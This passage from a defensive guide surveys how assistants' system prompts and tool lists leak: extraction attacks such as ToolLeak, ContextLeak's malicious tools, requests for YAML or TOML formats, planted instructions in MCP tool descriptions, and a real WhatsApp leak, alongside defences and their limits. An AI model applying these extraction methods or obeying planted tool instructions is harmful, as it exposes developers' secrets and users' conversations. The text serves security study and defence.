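| UFO | desktop | 79.32 | 17.07 | 3.33 |

ExtraHerO improves on the older attacks, which recovered almost nothing except from BrowserUse. But it recovered 32% of keywords on average, and more than half only from MobileAgent. This is hard to see from the similarity scores, because SeeAct scores nearly as high as MobileAgent with a tiny fraction of the keywords. Li and colleagues attribute this to SeeAct's very wordy tool descriptions, which the attack condensed. All six agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the figures may be higher or lower for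 current products.

These results limit the argument but don't refute it. An attacker who wants a complete copy of a long agent prompt will often fail. But the shop cares about keeping a single rule secret, and an attacker who recovers a third of the prompt may already have it.

### Leakage through a tool's parameters

A harness that hides the model's reasoning still has to pass on its tool calls for the tools to work. The model writes the arguments of those calls after reading everything in its input. If a tool's definition has a parameter for information about the assistant, the model may fill it from the system prompt, even though nobody has asked for the prompt in the chat. The model's training to refuse extraction requests covers filling in tool parameters less well than it covers conversations.

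Xie and colleagues named this weakness *ToolLeak* and tested it on six coding agents. The attacker is a user who installs the agent, connects their own tool, and reads what the agent sends to it. They don't need to target another user, because the developer ships the same system prompt to everyone. The developer also can't easily tell the attacker from a programmer who connects tools for work.

The researchers first simulated the agents by giving prompts from a public collection to five models. The text ToolLeak extracted had an average similarity to the prompt of between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the agent, while none of nine other attacks reached 0.70. The collected prompts may differ from the ones the companies use, but that doesn't affect this result, because the researchers had put those exact texts into the models' input.

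The real products' true prompts weren't available for comparison, so each attack was scored by the share it found of all the sentences recovered by any attack, using the best of ten trials. A score of 1.00 therefore means that an attack found every sentence in this pool, which may not contain the complete prompt. The ToolLeak attack did best for 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model, often scoring 1.00 where ordinary requests recovered nothing.

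In five of the other seven combinations, no attack recovered anything, and four of those five used GPT-5. But ToolLeak scored 1.00 against GPT-5 in the agent Cline, so the model alone doesn't decide the outcome. Xie and colleagues suspect that training made GPT-5 less likely to write system text anywhere, including in tool arguments. In the last two combinations, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary chat requests recovered more than ToolLeak did. On Cursor they recovered up to 78% of the pool, while ToolLeak recovered nothing. The model was apparently better protected against leaks through tool calls than through chat, so a developer who blocks one route can't assume the other is blocked too.

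For the shop, the risk depends on who writes its tools. Customers can't connect a tool to the assistant, but the courier can change the definition of `track_parcel` and could add a required text field for the model to describe its instructions in. The attack works only if the secret is in the model's input, the field can hold free text, and the harness forwards the argument unchecked. If the shop wrote all twelve tools itself, no outsider could create the field or read what the model put there.

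In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same mechanism against a different victim, the user who installs a tool the attacker has published. The attacker wants what the user has typed, the conversation so far, or the list of the user's other tools, but not the developer's system prompt. For the attack to work, the agent must choose the malicious tool over the others and then put the wanted information in the tool's arguments.

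The researchers trained a small language model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools that would get an agent to choose the tool and send it hidden material. They tested each candidate on a simulated user with a request, a history and a few harmless tools. A candidate scored zero if the agent ignored it and one point if the agent chose it, plus up to one more point depending on how much of the hidden material the agent sent. When the target was the user's request, the agent chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases across 200 new simulated users, and then passed the request on almost word for word.

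Tool lists leaked less completely. The agent chose the malicious tool for 86% of users, and in those cases the names it passed on had an average *F1* score of 0.68. F1, the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier for word overlap, here penalises both missing and invented tools. Three GPT models not used in the training chose the malicious tool less often, for between 56% and 85% of users, but their F1 scores were higher, between 0.89 and 0.92. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more exposed because they follow tool descriptions better. The simulated users had only three to five harmless tools each, and the attack became less effective when the researchers added more.

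The attack was much less successful at getting a real product to select the malicious tool. The researchers gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice of 20 tools, including a malicious one written to collect the conversation history. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the text it passed on was close to the real history, with a word-level similarity of 0.77. A 22% rate per request is still a concern because a user who makes many requests gives the tool many chances to be chosen.

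### Leaks that bypassed the model

All of these attacks try to extract the prompt from a model, and the results are uncertain. Some prompts can instead be read directly from the software. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and the program that users download contains its prompts. Outsiders had already read them by decompiling the program before March 2026, when a packaging error by Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code.

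In a more recent case, WhatsApp's public help pages contained instructions for its support chatbot, according to a WIRED report relayed in Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026). Browsers didn't display the instructions, but anyone could read them in a page's source code. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* reports that the US privacy company Redact began scanning the help centre on 8 October and found 102 blocks of instructions on 80 of its 545 pages. The blocks were under a label that included "LLMInclude". Presumably the chatbot received them along with the page it was consulting.

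One block had the heading "What not to say". On the page about deleting an account, the instructions told the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. Another block covered users who mentioned lawyers or legal action. It told the chatbot not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, even if the user had raised them first. Many other instructions were harmless, and some protected users. TecnoAndroid mentions one that told the chatbot not to suggest that a child give a false age.

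WhatsApp's spokesman Joshua Breckman told WIRED that a technical error had exposed the instructions and that the company had fixed it. He said WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. He didn't say how long the instructions had been public. РБК-Україна's *Скандальний злив коду* reports that WIRED's journalists found them in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, and that Meta had removed them from the live site by 18 October. The archived copies remain available.

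This is better evidence than any extraction attack in the experiments above produced. The text is exact, the archive confirms it, and the chatbot could not have made it up. Nobody asked the chatbot anything, so its training to refuse was irrelevant. But as TecnoAndroid points out, the find documents the rules that WhatsApp wrote for the chatbot and doesn't show how it behaved in real conversations.

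However a prompt gets out, it can end up in a public collection. Li and colleagues drew on three such collections on GitHub for their commercial prompts. Xie and colleagues took their coding-agent prompts from one of the three, which they say was compiled by a security researcher with a record of finding weaknesses in OpenAI's products. For four of the six agents, that collection lists the tool definitions separately from the instructions.

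The 87% figure is for one attacker making 100 attempts, but once anyone extracts the instructions and publishes them in one of these collections, later readers don't have to make any attempts, so rate limits on individual accounts don't affect them. The text in these collections is less certain than the WhatsApp text. Xie and colleagues call their collection a credible approximation because no extraction method guarantees the exact wording. Entries can also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues describe their extractions as a snapshot from January 2026 that the companies may since have revised.

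## What protects hidden instructions, and how far

The shop can try to hide its refund rule by telling the model not to reveal its instructions, blocking messages that look like extraction attempts, checking each reply before the customer sees it, or replacing the readable prompt with something the model can follow but can't quote. Each method makes some attacks harder. But they all work inside the conversation, so none would have helped WhatsApp, which mistakenly put its instructions on its own web pages. They also don't stop a customer from finding the refund limit by requesting refunds.

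### Telling the model not to reveal its instructions

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt to keep the prompt confidential. This makes the model more likely to refuse to reveal the prompt, but the model can still copy it because it is still in the input.

Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of this defence on four models, using prompts they knew. The plain version is one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration with users. The longer version is about 2,500 characters. It describes the families of strategies JustAsk uses and gives the model a fixed refusal to use when it recognises one. The table shows the embedding similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt, so a lower score means better protection.

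| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain instruction reduced similarity by 6% and the longer one by 18%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction raised similarity slightly, by 0.016, which could easily be chance.

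The test favoured the longer version, because that version described the same strategies that the attacker's program used. An attacker with a new strategy might do better. The longer version might also make the models refuse ordinary requests, because it lists flattery, urgency, and requests for a translation or a particular format as signs of an attack, and the shop's customers have everyday reasons for all of these. The test measured only leakage, so it doesn't show how many ordinary requests the models would have refused.

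However, the scores may understate how much both versions protect. The researchers built the test prompts from their earlier extractions, using a generic template that contains a name, a developer, the principles of helpfulness, safety and honesty, and a list of topics to refuse. A model that had never seen such a prompt might describe itself in much the same way, but the paper gives no score for that case. If an unprompted model scored 0.55, the fall from 0.719 to 0.587 would remove almost four-fifths of what the prompt added to the attacker's score, compared with about a quarter if it scored 0.20.

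Planted secrets would have avoided this problem. Zheng and colleagues put API keys and tokens in the prompts in earlier designs, but dropped them because they rarely appear in real prompts and "proved impractical to extract". That difficulty suggests that these four models protect an obvious secret better than they protect general guidelines. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini extracted planted codes from most of their models despite a similar instruction, but they tested a far wider range of models.

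### Why keywords fell further than similarity

Li and colleagues added a similar instruction to GPT-4o's system prompts, telling the model to ignore every request to output its instructions or reveal its configuration. They ran six attacks with and without it. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Keywords, no defence | Keywords, defended | Similarity, no defence | Similarity, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
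| Direct request | 13.44 | 2.67 | 54.08 | 49.42 |
| Request to continue a text | 24.92 | 14.81 | 62.54 | 47.41 |
| output2prompt | 1.11 | 1.79 | 42.40 | 43.18 |
| PRSA | 5.36 | 7.42 | 58.38 | 61.00 |
| T-GPS | 19.80 | 12.79 | 63.66 | 63.66 |
| ExtraHerO | 49.90 | 14.60 | 81.41 | 72.64 |

The choice of measure explains most of the apparent conflict between ExtraHerO's results and Zheng and colleagues' finding that a plain instruction hardly helps. The instruction cut ExtraHerO's keyword recall by 71%, but its sentence similarity by only 11%, which is much closer to Zheng and colleagues' 6%. With the instruction in place, ExtraHerO could still recover what an assistant was for and roughly how it worked, which is enough for a high similarity score. It recovered far fewer of the names, functions and constraints counted in the keyword score. Zheng and colleagues' generic prompts contained few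 such details, so their test could hardly have shown this loss.

The shop's £25 limit is a detail of this kind, so the encouraging keyword result is the more relevant one for the shop. But the attacker in this test was also easier to stop. None of the six attacks had been adapted to get around the instruction, and under the study's rules an attack ends as soon as the service recognises and refuses it. A real customer could open a new chat and try something else, as JustAsk does.

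The instruction did not weaken output2prompt or PRSA. Both are inversion attacks, so the model receives no request that it could refuse. Li and colleagues write that all the attacks degraded, but their figures show slightly higher scores for these two.

Some developers use a *sandwich defence*, which *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* defines as placing safety instructions before and after the system prompt. Nayan and colleagues place them around the user's message instead. In their tests, this version reduced PLeak's rate of exact prompt recovery from 92% to 52% on LLaMA 3.2, but only from 95% to 90% on Qwen 2.5. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

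### Requests for another format

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, show that an assistant's refusal to reveal its prompt when a developer asks for it directly proves little about whether the prompt is protected. They wrote 80 system prompts, each with sensitive material such as a secret key, and kept the 46 that no model disclosed when asked directly. They then asked for the same instructions in 13 other formats, including common configuration file formats such as YAML and TOML, and encodings such as Morse code and Base64, which replace every letter with other symbols.

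Models leaked their prompts most often when asked to write them in a configuration format. GPT-4.1-mini had refused every direct request, but it leaked some of the prompt in 96% of cases when asked for YAML, against 9% for Base64 and 7% for Morse code. The researchers had already checked that each model could produce the formats. They think models treat the request as a formatting task instead of a request for a secret, and that refusal training doesn't cover such tasks.

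The researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite the prompts. In their example, the original prompt labels a key strictly confidential and forbids the model to reveal, repeat or refer to it. The rewrite turns this into numbered rules: never reveal any part of the key or anything that would help reconstruct it, don't acknowledge that it exists, refuse any request that would require mentioning it, and put this rule above all others. The rules don't mention YAML or any other format. The table shows the percentage of prompts that leaked before and after rewriting.

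| Model | YAML, before | YAML, after | TOML, before | TOML, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 41.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.8 | 34.8 | 87.0 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9 | 4.3 | 63.0 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.1 | 54.3 | 87.0 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small | 65.5 | 24.1 | 75.9 | 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 76.7 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50.0 | 29.4 | 52.9 | 8.8 |

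Rewriting helped every model against these two formats, although LLaMA-3-8B then leaked slightly more often with a few of the others. Zheng and colleagues call their 18.4% reduction the practical upper bound for defences written into a prompt. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash make that claim look too strong, although the two studies use different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

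Sahu and colleagues found that adding one word to a request, asking for a "TOML comment" instead of "TOML", consistently raised the attack success rate. So an attacker who tries several phrasings would probably do better than the table suggests.

The study's measurements also have problems. GPT-OSS-120B both rewrote the prompts and judged whether they had leaked. It counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so a successful attack may not have revealed the secret key. The results for three models don't fit a set of 46 prompts. Granite's lowest score above zero, for example, is 2.94%, or one prompt in 34, so the models may not all have faced the same test. The study also didn't measure whether the assistants still did their jobs with the rewritten prompts.

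That last gap matters to the shop because its assistant has to apply the refund rule. An assistant can do its whole job without mentioning a secret key, so a rule never to acknowledge the key doesn't interfere with its work. But if the prompt forbids the model to say anything that would let someone work out the £25 limit, the model can't tell a customer to keep a £12 mug.

### Spotting the attacker's messages

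A service can also screen what users type before the model receives it. PromptGuard and LLMGuard, two publicly available tools, check each message separately. AdvGuard, developed by Nayan and colleagues, also compares the messages in a conversation with each other, because an attacker may spread an attempt to extract the instructions over many messages that each look harmless.

AdvGuard first gives each new message to a small language model trained on extraction attempts, which scores its risk from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8. If the message passes, AdvGuard computes its embedding and finds the most similar earlier message from the same user session. It links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold set in advance from 10,000 ordinary queries. Most harmless questions stay unlinked or form small groups, while someone who keeps rewording the same request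 builds up a large group.

Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. These may still be innocent, since someone revising a letter also sends many similar messages. A neural network therefore examines the pattern of links and makes the final decision. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard refuses everything else in that session.

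The researchers mixed queries from four attacks into five kinds of harmless traffic, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.40% of the harmless ones. Its advantage over other detectors was largest against LeakAgent, a program trained by trial and error to find requests that leak private text. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, while LLMGuard caught about 71% and PromptGuard about 35%. When the harmless traffic came from real conversations and similar multi-turn data, AdvGuard caught every attack query and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of the harmless ones.

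The study's F1 scores don't fit its stated mix of traffic. With nine harmless queries per attack, a recall of 99.95% and a false-alarm rate of 3.40% give an F1 of about 87%, but the paper reports 98.11%. The recall and false-alarm figures therefore seem safer to use.

The comparison between messages starts only when a group contains 30 related messages. JustAsk, by its own measure, needed only one attempt for most models. Against such a short attack, AdvGuard has only its first stage. The study reports that, on collections of extraction requests, many of them explicit, this stage alone caught at least 95% and flagged at most 1.20% of harmless queries. In conversational data, it caught 69% of attack queries and flagged between 1.88% and 18.30% of harmless ones, depending on the dataset. At the 69% rate, an attacker who needs only one message to get through could probably succeed within a few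 tries.

Ordinary customers also send far fewer than 30 related messages, so the first stage would cause most of the shop's false alarms too. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages a month, ten of which are extraction attempts. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the system would block about 1,000 harmless messages to catch at most ten attacks. Attacks were a thousand times more common in the test than in this example. The shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own customers' messages before deciding whether the protection was worth the annoyance. Speed is less of a concern, since AdvGuard adds an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

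AdvGuard also doesn't cover attackers who use several accounts, or instructions that arrive through a document or a tool. It would miss instructions hidden in a complaint email or in the courier's definition of `track_parcel`. Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting an attack between accounts requires more queries and makes the results harder to combine. That is true of long attacks but matters little for one that works in a message or two. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* warned in 2023 that an attacker with enough resources could probably get around classifiers of this kind, although they would make extraction harder.

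### Checking the reply

An output filter compares the model's reply with the system prompt before the user sees it. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, ordinary code checks whether the reply contains the whole prompt or a run of its words longer than a set threshold. If it does, the user receives a fixed refusal instead. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* tested a filter that looks for five-word matches and concluded that such filters don't prevent extraction in general.

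For example, suppose the shop's prompt contains the sentence "Refund orders under £25 without asking for the goods back." The model could tell a customer, "If it costs less than £25, you get your money back and can keep the item." This reply reveals the entire rule but shares no two consecutive words with it, so it would get past the filter. So would a translation into French or an encoding such as Base64. A stricter filter could block every reply containing "£25", but then the assistant couldn't tell customers the price of a £25 lamp.

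Nayan and colleagues' comparison of defences quantifies this weakness. The table gives the share of exact matches and the word overlap (ROUGE-L) for LeakAgent against Qwen 2.5, the model that leaked most without a defence.

| Defence | Exact match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich defence | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Output filter | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00 | 0.34 |

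The output filter removed four-fifths of the exact matches, but the recovered text still had a word overlap of 0.66 with the original, so counting only exact matches greatly overstates the filter's protection. AdvGuard's overlap of 0.52 was its worst result in the comparison, and its overlap under LeakAgent was at most 0.17 for the other three models. All four are small open models, one of them GPT-2 from 2019, and the secret prompts came from a public collection, so the ranking may not hold for current commercial products.

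A simple filter can even help an attacker confirm a guess. Someone who suspects that the prompt contains a certain sentence could ask the assistant to repeat it. If the shop's fixed refusal appears, the guess is probably right. According to Nayan and colleagues, PromptKeeper applies a statistical test to how likely the reply is and, if the test indicates a leak, generates a new reply using a dummy system prompt. The attacker then sees an ordinary answer instead of the refusal. But the developer needs the model's probabilities as well as its text, and an innocent customer whose reply triggers the test gets an answer generated without the shop's instructions.

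The shop could also ask a second model to judge whether a reply reveals the prompt's meaning. This should catch more paraphrases, but some replies are supposed to reveal part of that meaning. When the assistant correctly tells a customer to keep a broken mug, it discloses one consequence of the refund rule. The judge would have to distinguish that reply from a leak, although both contain some of the same information. It would also have to check the arguments of tool calls, which can leak the prompt.

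OWASP still prefers an independent check of the output to an instruction in the prompt, because training a model not to reveal its prompt doesn't guarantee it won't. An output filter runs in separate code, so a persuasive message to the model can't switch it off. With little effort, it also blocks the most obvious leak of a fixed string such as a password, though the password shouldn't be in the prompt at all.

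### Replacing the readable prompt

The defences so far leave a readable prompt in the model's input and try to stop it from leaking. Another approach replaces the prompt with something that has the same effect but contains no sentences to copy.

This is possible because a language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and does all its later computation from those numbers. Ordinary text produces only the embeddings of actual tokens, but the model can also process lists of numbers that don't match any token.

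ProxyPrompt, described by Zheng and colleagues, uses this fact. The developer starts with a readable prompt and a set of representative user queries. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusts a set of embeddings so that they can replace the prompt. The finished product uses these embeddings, and the readable prompt stays with the developer. Nayan and colleagues describe a related method, System Vectors (SysVec), which encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model.

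Both methods hide the wording of the instructions. The model doesn't have the original sentences, so an attacker can't persuade it to repeat them. The meaning is harder to hide, because the substitute works only if the model responds to it as it would to the instructions. An attacker can therefore ask the model to explain in its own words what it has to do. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), which also replaces the prompt with a hard-to-read substitute, considers this kind of attack. The paper reports 105 extraction attacks against normal and obfuscated prompts. The normal prompts often leaked in full, while the obfuscated ones leaked far less. In one example, the model described its role but omitted the critical instructions. One apparent leak consisted only of the word "poetic", which a manual check showed didn't refer to any actual instruction.

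Obfuscation did less well in Nayan and colleagues' comparison. Against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, it reduced exact matches from 0.95 to 0.04, but word overlap was still 0.61, about the same as with the output filter. On LLaMA 3.2, the overlap was only 0.25. So a substitute can protect the exact wording well but still reveal much of the content, depending on the model and the attack.

Even a perfect substitute can't hide what the assistant does, so a patient customer can still find the refund limit just as quickly. The optimisation may also introduce errors. For example, if the representative queries include no order close to £25, the substitute may reproduce the prompt's friendly tone but get the limit wrong. The shop would have to test for this, and presumably repeat the optimisation whenever it changed a rule or switched models.

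Most companies in the shop's position can't use these methods. ProxyPrompt needs access to the model's weights to calculate the adjustments, and a way to feed the resulting embeddings into the model. SysVec also needs access to the model's internals. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own servers can meet these requirements, but one who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic sends the system prompt as text, so the provider would have to build the protection into its service.

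### Taking the secrets out of the prompt

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what it puts in the prompt. According to OWASP, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers shouldn't use it as a security control. OWASP advises them to keep credentials, user roles and permission rules out of the prompt, and to enforce important limits in systems outside the model. A prompt written this way can leak without giving anyone unauthorized access.

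OWASP argues that a leaked prompt usually exposes an existing fault. Its example is a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily limit. If only the model enforces that limit, a customer may be able to persuade it to allow a larger transfer, and knowing the limit helps. Knowing it is useless if the bank's payment software rejects every transfer above $5,000.

The shop's prompt began with rules about tone and refunds. A developer in a hurry might also have added a permission rule and a password. The table applies OWASP's advice to each line.

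| Line in the prompt | What the shop should do | What an outsider can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short, apologise once, never joke about a late parcel | Leave it in | The style from any chat, and the wording from a successful extraction |
| Refund orders under £25 without asking for the goods back | Move the limit into the refund software | The approximate limit, by requesting several refunds |
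| Only staff may approve refunds or change delivery addresses | Remove it and check the user's rights in code | That customers can't do these things |
| Login for the courier's system | Store it where only the harness can read it | Nothing from the prompt |

The refund rule needs the most work. When a customer asks for a refund, the model calls `request_refund` with the order number. The refund software looks up the price, applies the limit and returns a decision for that order, such as letting the customer keep the goods. The model then tells the customer the decision. It never receives the number 25, so no extraction attack on the model can recover it.

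Customers can still work out the rule by comparing decisions, so it is also worth having the software limit how many no-return refunds each account can receive in a year. A customer who knows about the £25 rule could then exploit it only a few times a year per account. Unlike an instruction not to reveal the rule, this limit keeps working after someone posts the rule on a forum.

The shop should remove the permission line because it has the model make a decision that code should make. If a customer persuades the model to ignore the line, the assistant may approve a refund that only staff should approve. Server-side authorisation, in which ordinary code checks whether this user may perform this action, blocks the request even if the model makes it. The password can go too, because the harness can add it when contacting the courier. If the password was ever in the prompt, the shop should also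 change it, since someone may already have a copy.

Some instructions can't be moved into code. Code can compare a price with £25, but it can't easily decide whether a sentence about a late parcel is a joke, so the tone rules have to stay in the model's input. A competitor who extracts them can paste them into another product. This hardly matters for the shop, since anyone could write three similar lines in a few minutes.

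A company that sells an AI writing coach has a harder problem, because its product may consist mainly of several thousand words of carefully tested instructions. Those instructions contain no passwords or permissions to remove, and the model needs nearly all of them. A well-worded confidentiality rule and a check on replies are worth having in this case, since they stop some casual attempts and make a complete copy harder to get. The company could also run an open-weight model itself and replace the readable prompt. But a competitor can still subscribe, study the coach's feedback on a hundred essays, and write new instructions that produce much the same advice.

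## How an assistant's tool list becomes known

The shop can keep its refund limit from the model by putting it in ordinary code, but it can't hide a tool this way, because the model needs the tool's name, description and parameters to request it. The model's input therefore describes everything the assistant can do in that session. Customers need some of this information too, because an assistant that can't tell them what it does isn't much use. Disclosing the tool list can mean anything from giving a customer a helpful answer to giving a technical description of the shop's internal systems.

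### Five grades of disclosure

The table lists five levels of tool-list disclosure, each with an example from the shop. The last column applies the rule in Promptfoo's *Tool Discovery*, which documents a test developers can run on their own AI products.

| What becomes known | Example from the shop | Result under promptfoo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A general capability | "I can help with refunds" | Pass |
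| The existence of a restricted capability | "I can tell whether two accounts belong to one person" | Fail if the shop has prohibited its disclosure, otherwise pass |
| An exact tool name | `link_accounts` | Fail |
| A parameter schema | The order search takes one text field, `order_number` | Fail |
| Details of the system behind the tool | A named supplier hosts the order database | Unclear, since the rule covers APIs but doesn't mention databases |

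Promptfoo's example is account linking. If the developer has prohibited disclosure of that ability, a reply that mentions matching accounts to the same owner fails the test, even if it doesn't name the tool. A general offer to help with account questions passes. The developer has to state the prohibition explicitly in the test's description of the product. Calling the capability internal or forbidding its use isn't enough.

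The same reply can therefore pass for one shop and fail for another. A pass means the assistant followed the shop's policy, so pass rates aren't comparable between products with different policies. The shop should also be careful about putting the prohibition in the system prompt, because anyone who extracts a prompt that says "do not disclose the ability to link accounts" learns that the assistant can link accounts.

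*Information Disclosure*, by the security-testing company Escape, describes a test that reports a problem only if the assistant's reply contains a tool's name, description and parameters together, or at least two terms typical of tool schemas, such as `function_call`. A reply that only mentions `link_accounts` would pass, although the name alone reveals what the shop wants to hide. The test also doesn't check whether the tool exists, so an assistant that invented one in the right format would fail.

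More technical detail isn't always more harmful. A customer who sees the schema of `find_order` learns that the shop looks up orders by number, which they could already infer from the confirmation email. The shop would mind much more if customers learned from a plain-language description that it links their accounts.

### Asking the assistant

The simplest way to learn what tools an assistant has is to ask it. The best evidence comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools and publish in OpenAI's store. For *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) asked top-ranked GPTs for details of their files and tools, including the tools' functions and parameters. The requests covered three built-in tools, 40 custom tools and 24 files, and all succeeded without any special strategy.

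The researchers also rebuilt some GPTs themselves and confirmed that the details they extracted matched the ones they had put in, which makes confabulation an unlikely explanation for the result. But they had identified the tools from instructions they had already extracted, so the 100% figure excludes any tool those instructions didn't mention.

They also learned something about the system behind the tools. ChatGPT kept the developers' files in the same folder as files that users uploaded.

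Enkrypt AI's *Tool Name Discovery of Real World Agents* (2025) claims similar results for ChatGPT, Perplexity, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such attacks, and it admits that one of its example conversations contains hallucinated material. In one request, it asks ChatGPT for the tools of a "Deepseek agent", which is likely to produce invented ones. The attacks may well have revealed real tools, but the paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how often they work.

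An assistant that refuses to list its tools may still reveal them over several turns. A customer of the shop could ask what the assistant can do, then whether it can approve refunds, and then what would happen if her brother claimed a refund from the same address. The reply "I can't discuss how we connect accounts" reveals more than "I can only help with your own orders", because it implies that the shop connects accounts. She could also ask about an invented capability and compare the two refusals.

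Some testing tools automate this process. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure* lists separate probes for extracting the system prompt and the tools, both in the same category. The tool probe systematically questions an agent to list what it can do. Long conversations are harder to score because the assistant may only be repeating a tool name that the tester introduced earlier. Promptfoo therefore instructs its attack generator to avoid requests that only ask the assistant to repeat or rework details the tester supplied, including fictional schemas.

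A customer can also learn about a tool without asking. Models often write a sentence about their next step before they call a tool. In the shop's simple build, where the model has all twelve tools in every session, that sentence might be "I'll check whether this account is linked to any others before I request your refund." If the harness shows this sentence, the customer learns about account linking. Hiding everything except the final answer helps, but the final answer may also mention the check.

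Error messages can reveal configuration details. If a customer gives an order number in the wrong form, the order search may return an error that names the tool and the field it expected, and the model may repeat this when explaining what went wrong. When the order database is down, the raw error may include the name of the database server, which wasn't previously in the model's input. Customers can deliberately cause some of these errors by entering unusual values.

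### Text planted by an outsider

An outsider who can't talk to the assistant may still reach it through a request placed in a document or a tool result. Wu and colleagues tested this by placing their request in an application, such as a code editor, that the ChatGPT desktop program could read. The attack succeeded every time, but the researchers had told each GPT to follow the instructions in that application, which a real victim would have no reason to do.

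Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They gave ten models ordinary tasks with working MCP tools, and planted malicious instructions in tool descriptions, tool results or documents. One of their six attack goals is to make the agent save the names of its tools to a file. The benchmark checks the file afterwards, so an agent's claim to have saved the names isn't enough to count.

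The overall attack success rate of 40.35% combines tool-list disclosure with other goals, such as copying a phone number or stopping a program. Zhang and colleagues break their results down by type of attack and model rather than by goal, so they don't give a separate rate for tool-list disclosure. The results do show how much the position of the planted text matters. All figures are percentages.

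| Where the instruction appears | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 20.21 | 48.85 | 66.89 |
| Tool result posing as a message from the user | 45.69 | 0.33 | 46.89 |
| Tool result posing as an error | 39.21 | 1.31 | 65.90 |
| Retrieved document | 20.00 | 30.00 | 40.00 |

GPT-5 almost always ignored the fake messages and errors but followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. A developer who tested only one of these positions could get a badly misleading result. The figures for documents are less precise because each model was probably tested on only about 20 cases, given that every score is a multiple of 5%. All ten models are now old.

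Saving the tool list to a file doesn't deliver it to the attacker. Suppose a complaint email makes a shop's assistant write its tool names in a note on a customer's account. The benchmark would count an equivalent result as a successful attack, but only the shop's staff can read the note.

The maker of a malicious tool doesn't have this problem, because the tool receives whatever the model puts in its arguments. The code-formatting tool described earlier obtained GitHub Copilot's tool list this way, including each tool's name and purpose. According to Beretta and colleagues, the tool's description may not even have to ask for this information, because a parameter name such as `summary_of_environment_details` may be enough for the model to supply it. ToolLeak works in a similar way, but Xie and colleagues used it to obtain the system prompt, so their results don't measure tool-list disclosure.

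### Comparing tools with instructions

Wu and colleagues are unusual in scoring instructions and tools separately. A single request obtained the instructions of 80.2% of the top GPTs, compared with 100% for details of tools and files. The first figure is a share of GPTs and the second is a share of individual tools and files, so a GPT with 17 files counts 17 times in the second. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that tools leak more easily.

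The gap also almost disappears if the attacker keeps trying. The percentages fit a sample of 96 GPTs, of which 77 disclosed their instructions at the first request and 19 resisted. The researchers tried twelve other attacks on those 19. The best one, which places many examples before the request, succeeded against 84.2% of them, or 16. That brings the total to 93 of the 96 GPTs, or about 97%.

The study's test of defences comes closest to comparing the exposure of instructions with that of custom tools and files on the same products. The researchers rebuilt some of the GPTs and added text to their instructions telling them to protect both. The attack success rate for instructions fell from 96.3% to zero. For custom tools and files, it fell from 100% to 7.4% when the attacker asked directly, and to 22.2% when the request was in another application.

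So tool details still leaked sometimes after instructions had stopped leaking, even though the researchers attacked the instructions harder. All 13 attacks on the instructions had a success rate of zero, whereas the researchers tried only the basic request on the tools. More varied attacks might have raised the rate for tools.

But the two defences also differ. The one for instructions lists common attacks and gives the GPT a harmless reply to use instead. The one for tools lets the GPT describe its abilities in its own words but forbids names and specific details, much like promptfoo's rule. Giving one fixed reply is easier than deciding how much detail is acceptable. The numbers are also small, since the percentages fit 27 cases, which would make 7.4% two successes and 22.2% six.

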